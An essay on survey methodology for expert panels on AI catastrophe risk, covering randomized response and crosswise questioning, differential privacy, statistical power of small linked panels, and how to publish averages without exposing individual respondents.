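Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, looked for the opposite error. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donor organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Both are very rare in Germany, and direct questioning put both at practically zero. The crosswise method put them at 8% and 5%.

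Careless answering could produce such figures. People who pick "same" or "different" at random look to the formula like a group in which half have the trait. If a share r of respondents do this, the expected estimate is

(1 − r)π + r/2

If the true share were zero, r would have to be 16% to produce an estimate of 8%, and 10% to produce 5%. Höglinger and Diekmann couldn't trace the errors to any single cause, so random answering is only one possible explanation. But it would distort estimates of small shares most. If 10% of a panel answered at random, a true share of 30% would come out as 32%, which hardly matters. A true share of 3%, perhaps those who think catastrophe more likely than not, would come out as 7.7%.

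*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018), the most thorough test, recorded what people actually did. About 6,000 online workers played dice games for a $2 bonus and were then asked whether they had played honestly. In one game, players reported whether they had predicted a roll correctly, and their reported success rate, compared with chance, implied that about a quarter had cheated. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. Forced response did no better, but the unrelated-question method got 15% to admit it, and the crosswise method almost 30%.

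The crosswise method also classified 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. Among 100 players, it would gain about 5 true admissions over the direct question and add about 8 false ones. Its estimate of how many people cheated was the closest to the truth, but only because the false admissions partly offset the cheaters it missed. In the second game, where players knew that the survey had access to their rolls, about 70% of cheaters confessed when asked directly, the crosswise method overestimated cheating by about 8 points, and no method did better than the direct question.

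Disguising answers can also make people less candid. In nine experiments, *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that respondents worried that an innocent reply would look like a confession. The resulting estimates were often lower than those from direct questions, and some were negative. The problem disappeared when the behavior was desirable or when the researchers merely described it as desirable.

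The estimate can go negative if people whose true answer is no refuse to say yes when the coins require it. Suppose 100 experts take the two-coin version, and the 30 who are above 10%, whom the survey was designed to protect, all follow the instructions. About 25 people get two heads and must say yes, including 17.5 whose true answer is no. If half of those 17.5 say no instead, the "yes" replies fall from 40 to about 31, and the estimate falls from 30% to 12.5%. If all of them say no, the estimate falls to −5%.

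More recent reviews don't establish that the crosswise method is more accurate than direct questions. Schnell and Thomas (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared the two on 141 items and found that crosswise estimates were 4.9 points higher on average. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (2021) covers 45 studies and is more favorable to the method. In both reviews, however, a higher estimate counts as a better one. Höglinger and Diekmann got an estimate of about 4.9 points from people who had never had the disease, so false positives could account for the average gain.

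The list method has had fewer tests. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two that checked it against individual records, and it did worse than direct questions in both. In a survey of Ugandan firms, about 18% of the tax evasion it picked up was false, compared with 5% for direct questions. In the other test, on voting, respondents seem to have given a plausible count without working through the list.

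Some evidence supports disguising answers. In a laboratory experiment, *Eliciting private information with noise* found that randomized response increased truth-telling, even when the truth made the speaker look worse. But the paper's mathematical analysis shows that honesty is only one of many stable outcomes, because what people do depends on how they expect others to behave and to interpret their replies.

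### Would AI researchers follow the instructions?

No published survey of AI researchers appears to have used any of these methods. The closest work is *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026), which used list experiments to look for hidden beliefs in AI models rather than in the people who build them. Surveys of AI experts on awkward subjects have relied on anonymity instead. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), for instance, experts anonymously rated up to 50 statements about what AI labs should do.

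AI researchers might do better than online workers because they understand probability and can check for themselves how much a spinner hides. Schnell and Thomas found that the crosswise method was more likely to give different results from direct questions among highly educated groups such as students, which could mean that educated people trust the method more. But we can't tell whether their answers were truer, because most of these studies had nothing to check them against. Also, 88% of the players in the dice games had attended at least some college.

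Respondents can also understand randomized response without trusting it. In an experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, at least 79% of respondents in every randomized-response group said they completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them fully anonymous.

A mathematically trained respondent may have a better reason to break the rules. An expert at a lab might believe the risk is 2% but get coin flips that require her to say yes. She can work out that anyone who sees her answer will then think it 56% likely that she puts the risk above 10%, up from 30%. If she said no, the figure would fall to 12.5%. The fear that John and colleagues found is therefore partly correct, and explaining the formula better won't remove it.

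She might also ask who tosses the coin. If the survey page does it, the host could record the result and undo the disguise. Höglinger and Jann avoided this by asking people to privately pick one of twelve numbered fields before the page revealed the instruction behind each. A real coin is simpler, and a security-minded expert will probably prefer it.

Organizers who want to try the method can take steps to reduce and measure its errors. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model*, tested fuller instructions and comprehension checks as a remedy for false positives. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues used a control question with a known answer to detect random answering and correct for it in surveys of elite athletes about doping. An AI panel could similarly include a disguised question about something that applies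 to almost nobody, such as having had Chagas disease. If the resulting estimate is that 6% of experts have had it, the answers on catastrophe need a similar discount.

Disguise is also hard to combine with the rest of a panel like LEAP. Nobody can score a disguised forecast for accuracy, and disguising a "yes" is pointless if Ruth is then asked to explain her reasoning.

### Repeated answers and epsilon

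The protection also weakens each time a panel repeats the question. With Warner's spinner, a person above 10% says "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so each "yes" triples the odds that the respondent is above 10%. Before Ruth replies, those odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. One "yes" raises them to 1.29, a probability of 56%. If she spins once in each of four waves and says "yes" every time, the odds rise to 0.43 × 3⁴ ≈ 35, a probability of about 97%.

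| "Yes" replies in four waves | Chance that she is above 10% | How often someone above 10% gives this many | How often anyone else does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 32% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 79% | 42% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 42% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 32% |

In a panel of 339 where 30% of members hold estimates above 10% and nobody changes their mind, about 33 people would say yes in all of the first four waves, and 32 of them would really hold an estimate above 10%. They can be identified only because their four replies are linked. After twelve waves, a typical member with an estimate above 10% would have said yes nine times and no three times, which would make it 99.7% certain that they hold that view.

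Differential privacy puts a number on this kind of leak. A way of answering is differentially private with parameter epsilon (ε) if, for every possible reply and any two true answers a and b,

P(reply | a) ≤ e^ε × P(reply | b)

In other words, no reply can be more than e^ε times as likely under one belief as under another, so it can't multiply a snooper's odds by more than that. An epsilon of zero means the reply reveals nothing, and larger values mean less protection. For Warner's spinner, the largest ratio is p/(1 − p). With p = 0.75, this ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. With p = 0.9, ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The version of forced response in which a "no" is proof has no finite epsilon.

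Epsilons add up when someone answers repeatedly with fresh randomness. Four waves at ln 3 give 4 ln 3 ≈ 4.4, which corresponds to the factor of 81 above. Unlike k-anonymity, the guarantee holds whatever else the snooper knows about Ruth. In *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy*, Bullek, Garboski and colleagues (2017) used randomized response to study whether people believe this kind of promise. Organizers can also collect undisguised answers and add noise only to the totals they publish, which takes far less noise but requires respondents to trust whoever holds the file.

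The definition also shows why exact estimates are so hard to disguise. The standard method adds random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak. To give a number between 0 and 100 the same protection as Warner's spinner, the noise would have to have a standard deviation of 129 percentage points. Ruth might have to report that the chance of catastrophe is −85%. The average of 100 such answers would have a standard error of at least 13 points.

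Ruth can stop the leak by not spinning again, but then it matters what she does if she changes her mind, say from 8% to 20%.

| What Ruth keeps between waves | What her replies show if her view stays the same | What they show if she moves from 8% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing. She spins every time | More with every wave | A switch from "no" to "yes" may be chance |
| The result of her first spin | No more than the first reply did | Her reply always switches, so the change is exposed |
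| Her first reply, until her view crosses 10% and she spins again | No more than the first reply did | Her reply switches 62.5% of the time, and a switch proves that she changed her mind |
| Her first reply, permanently | No more than the first reply did | Nothing, so the panel can't measure the change |

A crosswise question that uses the same birthday in every wave belongs in the second row, because the birthday acts as a spin that never changes. An organizer might reuse the birthday to keep the questionnaire consistent, without noticing that every change of mind would then be visible in the file. The direction of each change is only partly hidden, since a switch from "same" to "different" is three times as likely to mean that someone's estimate rose as that it fell.

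A survey can use both kinds of randomness. Ruth spins once to get a permanent disguised reply, and in each wave a fresh spin decides whether she reports it or its opposite. RAPPOR, a system Google described in 2014 and used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, works in roughly this way. However many waves a snooper sees, they can learn at most the permanent reply, so their suspicion never rises above 56% as long as her view doesn't change. A single change in her reports doesn't prove that her view changed, either. But if both spins use p = 0.75, the standard error for 100 experts in one wave doubles again to about 20 points, and their answers give about as much information as five direct ones. Chrome has enough users for the estimates to be useful despite this error, but a panel of a few hundred experts is too small. A panel that wants to use randomized response at all should probably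 use it for only one yes-or-no question, asked of everyone once, in the same wave.

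## Calculating what a small panel can detect

A panel's average can move by several points between waves even if nobody's belief has changed, because people rarely give the same number twice. Organizers need to know how large a true change must be to tell it from chance. The usual measure is the minimum detectable change, the smallest true change that a study has an 80% chance of finding statistically significant. A result is statistically significant if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large.

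### Linked answers and separate samples

Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers in each wave, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's answers in the two waves. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to the others, and 0 if the first answer is no help in predicting the second. If x is a person's first answer and y the second, the variance of the change is

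Var(y − x) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Averaging over n people divides this by n, and the standard error is the square root:

SE = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 25 percentage points, ρ = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is 1.58 points. An estimated change must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Estimates fall below the true change half the time, so the true change must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for the estimate to pass it 80% of the time. The minimum detectable change is therefore 2.8 × 1.58, or about 4.4 points.

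If a different hundred people answer each time, ρ is zero, the standard error is 3.54 points and the minimum detectable change is 9.9 points. *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys* (Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen, 2023) rearranges the formula to give the number of people needed. Detecting a 3-point change takes 218 people in a linked panel, or about 1,090 in each of two separate samples.

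The gain from linking depends entirely on ρ.

| ρ | Minimum detectable change, 100 linked people | Size of each separate sample that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.9 points | 125 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 points | 200 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 points | 500 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 points | 1,000 |

Nobody seems to have published this correlation for AI risk estimates, and figures from other fields vary widely. *Evaluating the impact of an integrated KIPP and positive psychology course* reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for 116 Chinese students who rated their happiness, depression and anxiety before and after a course. *Examining the effectiveness of Prostatic hyperplasia education* reports a correlation of only 0.19 for 32 people tested before and after teaching. An organizer should measure ρ in the first two waves before relying on 0.8. The σ of 25 is also a guess, and probably a cautious one. The nine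 estimates in the earlier example, from 1% to 50%, have a standard deviation of 16 points, and using that figure would reduce 4.4 to 2.8.

These formulas apply to averages. With the same σ and ρ, one person's change has a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so Ruth's move from 10% to 20% could easily be noise. The noise is probably smaller for people who give low numbers, but a single ten-point change is still weak evidence that someone has changed her mind.

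Tracking only the most worried experts can also mislead. If the average is 15% and ρ is 0.8, people who said 50% in the first wave will average about 43% in the second, even if the panel's average hasn't moved, because some of them gave an unusually high number the first time. A journalist could easily report this drop as alarmed experts calming down.

### The same people without links

Suppose the same hundred people answer both times, but the survey is anonymous and nobody can pair their answers. The estimate of the average change is as precise as in the linked panel, because each person's tendency to answer high or low still cancels out. But the researchers can't calculate ρ, so they can't show how precise the estimate is. If they treat the waves as separate samples, they will get a standard error of 3.54 points, when the true one is 1.58.

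They will then call a change significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 3.54 = 6.9 points. This threshold almost eliminates false alarms, but a true change of 4.4 points would be detected only about 6% of the time, compared with 80% in the linked panel. The minimum detectable change rises to 6.9 + 0.84 × 1.58, or 8.3 points.

Källestedt, Rosenblad and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital employees' theoretical knowledge*, tested Swedish hospital staff on resuscitation before and after training. They couldn't match each person's two tests because they had kept them anonymous to get more replies, though they expected about 85% of those who took the second test to have taken the first. To get reliable significance tests, they used bootstrapping, which repeats a calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. This probably didn't solve the problem, because resampling two unlinked files can't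 recover which answers came from the same person. It hardly mattered in their case, because about 2,000 people took each test at the main hospital and the share who got at least half the answers right rose from 39% to 84%.

Researchers with a small panel could instead assume a value for ρ. *Assessing Group Change Under Conditions of Anonymity and Overlapping Samples* (Bedeian and Feild, 2002) suggests using the known reliability of the questionnaire if everyone is expected to change by about the same amount. This is risky for AI forecasts, because some people may update a lot and others not at all. If the researchers assume 0.8 and the true value is 0.5, then when there is no change, more than one in five of their tests will still find one.

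### Missed and false matches

In most real panels, researchers can link some people's answers between rounds but not others'. Suppose the code fails for 25 of the 100 returning experts. If the researchers use only the 75 linked pairs, the standard error is 25 × √(0.4/75) = 1.83 points and the minimum detectable change rises from 4.4 to 5.1 points.

They can do better if they know the other 25 are the same people. Pomponio, Fosdick and colleagues (*Mistaken identities lead to missed opportunities*, 2023) estimate ρ from the linked pairs, adjust it downward to be cautious, and apply it to everyone. They simulated studies of 50 people in which half the pairs could be linked and the true change was a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be 6.25 points here. Treating the waves as separate samples detected the change 15% of the time, using only the linked pairs 29%, and their method 46%.

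The method assumes that nobody has left or joined, and Pomponio and colleagues tested it only on data that follow a bell curve. In an expert panel, some unlinked answers will come from leavers and newcomers. If all 25 do, comparing everyone's averages can detect only changes of at least 6.3 points, which is worse than using the 75 pairs alone. Comparing everyone's averages also measures what Elkasabi and colleagues call "net change", while the pairs measure "gross change", the change among people who answered twice. A panel may want to report both.

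Now suppose all hundred links exist, but five of them join two different people. Those five differences have a variance of 2σ² = 1,250 instead of 250, so the average variance is

0.95 × 250 + 0.05 × 1,250 = 300

The standard error becomes √(300/100) = 1.73 points, and the minimum detectable change is about 4.9. Losing 17 of the 100 links would reduce precision by the same amount, so each false match does roughly as much harm as three missed ones.

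| What the researchers have | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|
| 100 correct links | 4.4 points |
| 100 links, 5% of them false | 4.9 points |
| 75 correct links | 5.1 points |
| 75 links, 5% of them false | 5.6 points |
| The same 100 people, no links | 8.3 points |
| Two separate samples of 100 | 9.9 points |

So even poor linkage is much better than none, as long as the errors are random. If they aren't, for example because codes fail more often for lab staff, a larger panel won't remove the bias. In simulations with hospital data, *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* found that linkage errors caused the most bias when they were more common in one hospital or among infected patients.

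Linkage errors also matter more when researchers treat a missing link as an outcome. *Administrative Data Linking and Statistical Power Problems in Randomized Experiments* (Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues, 2019) examines outcomes such as arrest, where researchers count anyone they can't find in the police records as not arrested. In an experiment with 750 people, a realistic amount of linkage error reduced the chance of detecting an effect from 80% to 60%. Requiring exact matches often made the problem worse because it missed so many true matches. A panel that studies dropout has the same problem, because an expert whose code failed looks the same as one who left.

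### The cost of randomized response

Randomized response adds far more noise than bad codes do. Suppose a hundred people use Warner's spinner with p = 0.75 in each of two waves to say whether their estimate is above 10%. The spinner adds a variance of 0.0075 to the estimated share in each wave. Even if nothing else varied, the standard error of the change would be √(2 × 0.0075), or 12.2 percentage points, and the minimum detectable change would be 34 points. For example, the share above 10% would have to rise from 30% to 64% to be reliably detected.

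The next table adds the ordinary variation between people. It assumes that 30% of people are above 10% and that the correlation between a person's true answers in the two waves is 0.8.

| How 100 people answer in each wave | Minimum detectable change in the share |
|---|---|
| Directly, linked | 8 points |
| Directly, separate samples | 18 points |
| With a fresh spin each time, linked | 35 points |
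| With a fresh spin each time, separate samples | 39 points |
| With the first spin kept, linked | 16 points, but the file shows who changed sides |

Linking each person's answers across surveys barely helps when people spin again each time, because it removes the noise from differences between people but not the noise from the spinner. To detect a ten-point change, a linked panel would need about 66 people if they answered directly, or about 1,240 if they spun again for each survey.

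Checking whether people follow the instructions takes even more respondents. For one pair of disguised questions, *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* calculates that a survey would need around 10,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that 5% were not following the instructions. Two pairs would reduce this to about 4,000, which is still more than the assumed size of the AI safety field.

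### The power of a candor experiment

The candor experiment compares separate groups of experts, so it can't benefit from linking. With 150 people per version, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/150) = 2.9 points, and the experiment can detect differences of about 8 points or more. Even if it found no difference, the margin of error would be 5.7 points, so it might well miss a five-point drop in answers caused by fear.

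The earlier explanation of the three-group design used invented results of 10%, 13% and 15%. Detecting the 3-point effect of changed answers would take about 1,090 people per group, and detecting the 2-point effect of changed participation would take about 2,450. No panel drawn from a field of 3,000 could detect either effect. A one-off survey the size of AI Impacts' 2023 survey would come closer, since with 2,778 respondents split into three groups it could detect differences of about 3.3 points. Such a survey would suit the experiment better than LEAP, although people with something to fear might be a small part of the sample.

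A panel of lab staff alone is too small to detect anything but a very large difference. Twenty people from leading AI companies, split into two groups of ten, could reveal only a difference of about 31 points or more. Even that figure is too low, because the 2.8 multiplier is too small for tiny groups. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact calculation when groups have fewer than about 30 people, which gives 33 points here.

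Running the small experiment anyway could do harm. If the true difference were 5 points, the experiment would produce a significant result about 7% of the time. Those results would all overstate the size of the difference at least fourfold, and about one in nine would point in the wrong direction.

Low acceptance rates limit the precision organizers can gain by pairing similar experts, such as two engineers with the same experience, and giving one of each pair the anonymous version. The design requires organizers to assign versions before sending invitations, so if 10% of experts accept, both members of a pair will take part only about 1% of the time. *Don't Drop the Singletons* (2026) shows how quickly the usual paired test loses power when members drop out independently. An earlier answer from each person would improve precision more, but nobody can link it to that person's later anonymous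 answer.

### Surveying most of a small field

The one statistical advantage of a small field is that a survey can reach a large part of it. If n people out of N answer, the finite population correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − n/N). For 339 people out of 3,000, this factor is 0.94, which reduces the standard error by only 6%. For a company with 40 safety staff, 30 of whom answer in both waves, it is 0.5, so the minimum detectable change in their average would fall from 8.1 points to 4.0.

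Naqvi and colleagues give the finite population correction for surveys that estimate a share of a fixed group. Estimating a share to within five points takes 384 replies from a very large population, but only 218 from a population of 500. For comparisons between groups, they use the ordinary formulas without the correction.

There are several reasons for an AI panel to be careful with it:

- It assumes that the people who answered are a random sample. If 30 of 40 staff reply and the ten most frightened stay away, the correction makes a biased number look precise.
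- It removes the error from not asking everyone, but not the noise in each answer. If all hundred people in a tiny field answered twice, the correction would put the standard error at zero. Their average could still move by a point or two because they answered on different days.
- It doesn't reduce the noise from a spinner, which is there however many people answer.
- It doesn't help a candor experiment. Even if an entire field of 300 took part, 150 in each version, nobody would know what each person would have said in the other version. The minimum detectable difference would still be about 8 points.

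The correction is also wrong if the organizers want to generalize beyond the people in the field today, for example to claim that a certain kind of news makes experts more worried.

### Skewed estimates, medians and log-odds

Most risk estimates are low, but a few are very high. If one person in a hundred changes their estimate from 5% to 95%, the average rises by 0.9 percentage points, a fifth of the minimum detectable change. Using the median limits this effect. So does converting each estimate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the low values and usually makes the distribution more symmetrical.

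Consider a panel of a hundred whose log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The median estimate is 10%, and about two-thirds of the answers lie between 2% and 33%. If ρ is 0.8 on the log-odds scale, the panel could detect these shifts in the typical estimate:

| Measure | Linked | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | From 10% to 12.7% | From 10% to 16.8% |
| Median | From 10% to 15.2% | From 10% to 19.0% |

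Linking each person's answers across surveys helps the median less because a small change in rank can move someone across it. If people's answers in two surveys have a correlation of 0.8, the sides of the median they fall on have a correlation of about 0.59.

Real medians move less smoothly than this. People favor round numbers, so the median may stay at 10% while dozens of experts raise their estimates, then jump to 15% when a few more do. Organizers can find the margin of error by bootstrapping the linked file, resampling each person's two answers together to preserve the correlation. They should report the change in the median rather than the median of the individual changes, which is zero if most people repeat their old answer, even if everyone else has become far more worried.

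Log-odds have a different drawback. Going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 53%, so a few skeptics who move between tiny numbers can dominate the average. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, so organizers have to replace it with a small number, which they should choose before seeing the data. It would be sensible to report the median for readers, test for change with log-odds, and be suspicious if the two disagree.

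### More waves and smaller groups

Adding waves may improve detection only slightly. Suppose a fifth of the variance in each wave is noise independent from wave to wave, which is one way to get ρ = 0.8. With a panel of 100 people, comparing only the first and fourth annual waves can detect a total change of 4.4 points. Fitting a straight line through all four waves lowers this only to 4.2 points. If opinion instead shifts once, between the second and third waves, comparing the average of the first two with the average of the last two can detect a change of 3.1 points. Real opinions drift, so errors in neighboring waves are probably similar and the gains smaller.

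Frequent waves also produce more false alarms. A monthly panel that tests each of the year's 11 month-to-month changes has roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result when nothing has changed. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 11, which raises the minimum detectable change from 4.4 to 5.8 points. Organizers can avoid most of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

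Hierarchical models offer some help with small groups. They assume that groups of experts differ from each other by a limited amount, and pull each group's estimate toward the panel's average, with the smallest groups moving most. Suppose 27 lab employees raise their estimates by 8 points on average, while the panel as a whole goes up by 2. The standard error for the lab staff is 3.0 points. If true changes typically differ between groups by about 2 points, the model gives the lab staff's own result a weight of

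2²/(2² + 3.0²) ≈ 0.3

and estimates their change as 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8 points. The margin of error shrinks from 6 points to about 3.

This is a reasonable way to avoid overreacting to 27 people, but the extra precision comes from assuming that the groups are alike. If lab staff are different, for example because they have suddenly become less afraid to answer, the model will understate the difference. Four or five types of expert are also too few to estimate reliably how much groups typically differ, so the organizers largely have to choose that number themselves. They should publish the plain group averages too.

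### LEAP's repeated question

The best real example is LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040, the only matched comparison it has published so far. On the ten-level scale, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 participants in both waves, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't include a standard deviation, a correlation, a standard error or the number of experts among the 264, so readers can't calculate the margin of error on the 0.20 rise, the minimum detectable change, or how much precision the linking gained. Murphy and colleagues report that disagreement between forecasters accounts for 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts and individual uncertainty for 49%. This split can't be used in place of ρ, because it describes how unsure people were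 when they answered, not how much their answers changed later.

Still, a rough calculation suggests that the rise of 0.20 levels is probably not due to chance. LEAP began with 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 must be experts. If changes follow a bell curve and 26% of them exceed one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. The standard error for 204 experts would then be 0.06 and the minimum detectable change about 0.17, so a rise of 0.20 would be more than three standard errors from zero. It would lose significance only if the standard deviation were above roughly 1.5, which would require the people who moved by more than one level to have typically moved by nearly three.

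The count of large moves is much weaker evidence. About 40 people went up by more than one level and 29 went down, and a split at least that uneven would happen roughly a quarter of the time if both directions were equally likely. The larger rise among superforecasters could also easily be due to chance. There were at most 60 of them, so the gap of 0.19 between their rise and the experts' is only about 1.4 standard errors.

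One published result is statistically significant whatever the correlation. The share of matched experts who thought level 8, a "technology of the century", the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. A net gain that large would be unlikely to arise by chance even if every expert who first chose level 8 had abandoned it and the entire 53% were new to it. But some of the experts who switched to level 8 may have come down from level 9, so the result doesn't by itself show that experts expect more from AI. It is also one of several results the institute could have chosen to highlight.

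Such figures are often missing. *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, a review of studies that measured the same outcome twice, notes that the correlation needed to judge the precision of a change is usually unavailable. LEAP could report the number of matched experts, the standard deviation of their changes and the correlation in one line. For a group of 200 or more, this would reveal almost nothing about any individual expert.

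## Publishing results without exposing respondents

Anyone with tables of averages from two waves can sometimes work out one person's answer by subtracting one total from the other. Suppose six panelists from one organization put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average. One leaves before the next wave, and the other five repeat their answers, which average 8%. The six answers added up to 6 × 20 = 120 points and the remaining five add up to 5 × 8 = 40, so the person who left must have said 80%.

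### Recovering one answer from two averages

If n people average m₁, and all but one of them later average m₂ without changing their answers, the missing person's answer is

x = n × m₁ − (n − 1) × m₂

A minimum group size doesn't prevent this. Organizers who refuse to publish an average for fewer than five people would still publish both of these averages. Raising the minimum to 50 wouldn't help if a group shrank from 51 to 50, because the two groups would still differ by one person. The snooper may well know who that person is, since people tend to announce job changes.

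The calculation is less reliable if the other five change their answers. If each person's change has a standard deviation of 15.8 points, as assumed earlier, the snooper's estimate will typically be off by 15.8 × √5 ≈ 35 points. The usual way of reporting a linked panel removes this protection. Suppose the organizers write that the average for the five people who answered both times went from 8% to 11%. The 8% is from the same wave as the earlier 20% average for all six, so the leaver's answer must have been 80%, whatever the others answered later. Breaking a change down by stayers, joiners and leavers is riskier still, because if only one person left, the leavers' average is that person's answer.

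Medians reveal less, but they can still narrow down one person's answer. If the median of six people's answers is 10% and falls to 6% when one person leaves, the third-lowest answer was 6% and the fourth-lowest was 14%, so the person who left answered at least 14%.

The same subtraction works within a single wave if the organizers publish a total next to its parts.

| Company staff | People | Average |
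|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 | 12% |
| Policy staff | 5 | 16% |
| Economists | 1 | Withheld |
| All | 26 | 15% |

The 26 respondents averaged 15%, for a total of 390 points. The 20 engineers averaged 12% and the five policy staff averaged 16%, which accounts for 240 + 80 = 320 points. Readers can subtract to find that the only economist answered 70%, even if the organizers withhold that figure. Organizers can prevent this by also withholding the policy staff's average, so that readers can work out only that the economist and the policy staff together averaged 25%. But a separate chart of "company staff excluding economists" would expose the economist again.

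### Minimum group sizes

Statistical agencies set different minimums.

| Source | Rule |
|---|---|
| Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005) | Some US agencies require at least three respondents in a table cell, others five |
| US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, *Cell Size Suppression Policy* | No published counts from 1 to 10 |
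| Brandt, Franconi and colleagues, *Guidelines for the Checking of Output Based on Microdata Research* (2010), for European statistical offices | At least ten people in a cell, and no cell with more than 90% of its row or column |
| UK Higher Education Statistics Agency, rounding and suppression rules | Counts rounded to the nearest five, and no averages for seven people or fewer |

The 90% rule is for groups in which nearly everyone gives the same answer, such as a company where 11 of 12 panelists put the risk above 10%.

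Ten people seems a sensible minimum group size for publishing an average from an expert panel, whose members know a lot about each other. LEAP's roughly 27 top-lab staff would meet this minimum as one group, but few individual labs would. The minimum should also apply to the differences between groups. Any two groups with published averages should contain either the same people or at least ten people who are in one group but not the other. Someone could also expose respondents by combining three or more tables, which is harder to check for by hand. Statistical offices use software such as τ-ARGUS to choose which cells to withhold.

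### Other remedies and what they lose

| Remedy | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Broader groups | Differences within them, such as between two AI companies |
| Withholding linked cells | Some results that would have been safe to publish alone |
| Fixed reporting groups | Up-to-date group membership |
| Rounding | Small differences and changes |
| Delayed release | Usefulness for current decisions |
| Synthetic data | Rare patterns, and any relationship the model missed |
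| Supervised access | Speed, and the public's ability to check for itself |

With fixed reporting groups, respondents stay in the group they joined at enrollment, so if someone moves from a lab to a nonprofit, the move itself doesn't change either group's average. Leaving the panel is harder to hide. The organizers could keep each leaver's last answer in the average until at least ten people have left or joined, and tell readers they are doing so. But if a tenth of 27 lab staff leave each year and nobody joins, reaching ten takes almost four years. For a group that small, it is probably better to publish results less often.

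Rounding works well in larger groups, because working out one person's answer from two averages magnifies the rounding errors. If the averages before and after one person leaves a group of n are both rounded to the nearest r points, that person's answer is uncertain by up to r(2n − 1)/2 points in either direction.

| Group shrinks from | Rounded to 0.1 points | Rounded to 1 point | Rounded to 5 points |
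|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | ±0.6 | ±5.5 | ±27.5 |
| 27 to 26 | ±2.7 | ±26.5 | More than ±100 |
| 100 to 99 | ±10 | ±99.5 | More than ±100 |

These are worst cases. For 27 people and whole-point rounding, the typical error is about 11 points. In the six-person example, rounding to the nearest five points would give averages of 20% and 10%, and a snooper could still work out that the leaver said at least 42.5%. But rounding to whole points loses almost no useful information, since a panel of 100 can't reliably detect changes smaller than about four points.

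A delay protects Ruth from her current manager, but it doesn't make the data harder to match to her. Li warns that interview transcripts may become easier to identify over time, as participants publish the work they described and AI models improve.

Synthetic data are artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble the real ones. A model that fits the real data too closely may reproduce actual respondents' records, while a looser one may leave out the few experts whose views changed sharply. Synthetic records are therefore better for developing an analysis than for drawing conclusions. The US Census Bureau used them this way for years with its SIPP Synthetic Beta, a file of artificial household records. Researchers wrote their programs using the file, and the bureau ran those programs on the confidential data and checked the results before releasing them.

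A panel could offer the same service or let approved analysts work with the real file on a supervised computer. Analysts should preferably come from outside AI, because a statistician is less likely than a safety researcher to recognize Ruth. Someone other than the organizers should decide who gets access, because the organizers could turn away their critics.

### Adding noise to published averages

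All these rules depend on guessing what a snooper knows. Differential privacy works without that guess, and organizers can apply it to the published figures instead of to each answer. With ε = 1, a snooper who thought there was a 30% chance that Ruth put the risk above 10% could raise that estimate to at most 54% after seeing the figures.

The standard method comes from *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006). Suppose 60 people give answers between 0 and 1. One person can move the average by at most 1/60. The organizers add Laplace noise with a scale of 1/60 divided by ε, and since the standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, ε = 1 gives

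√2/60 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

This much noise is tolerable. If the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average has a standard error of 3.2 points without the noise and 4.0 with it. But epsilons add up across waves, so dividing a total of 1 equally over ten waves leaves 0.1 for each and raises the noise in each to about 24 points, which would hide almost any change in expert opinion. The organizers could instead use an epsilon of 1 in every wave, but after ten waves, the guarantee would only limit the change in the snooper's odds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

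Organizers can recover a lot of precision by publishing fewer or better-chosen numbers. Each row of the next table uses a total epsilon of about 1 for the same 60 people.

| What they publish | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| One wave's average | 2.4 points |
| Ten separate averages, Laplace noise | 24 points each |
| Ten separate averages, Gaussian noise | 20 points each |
| One average over all ten waves | 2.4 points |
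| Average change from first to last wave | 4.7 points |
| The same change, counting no one's move as more than 20 points | 0.9 points |

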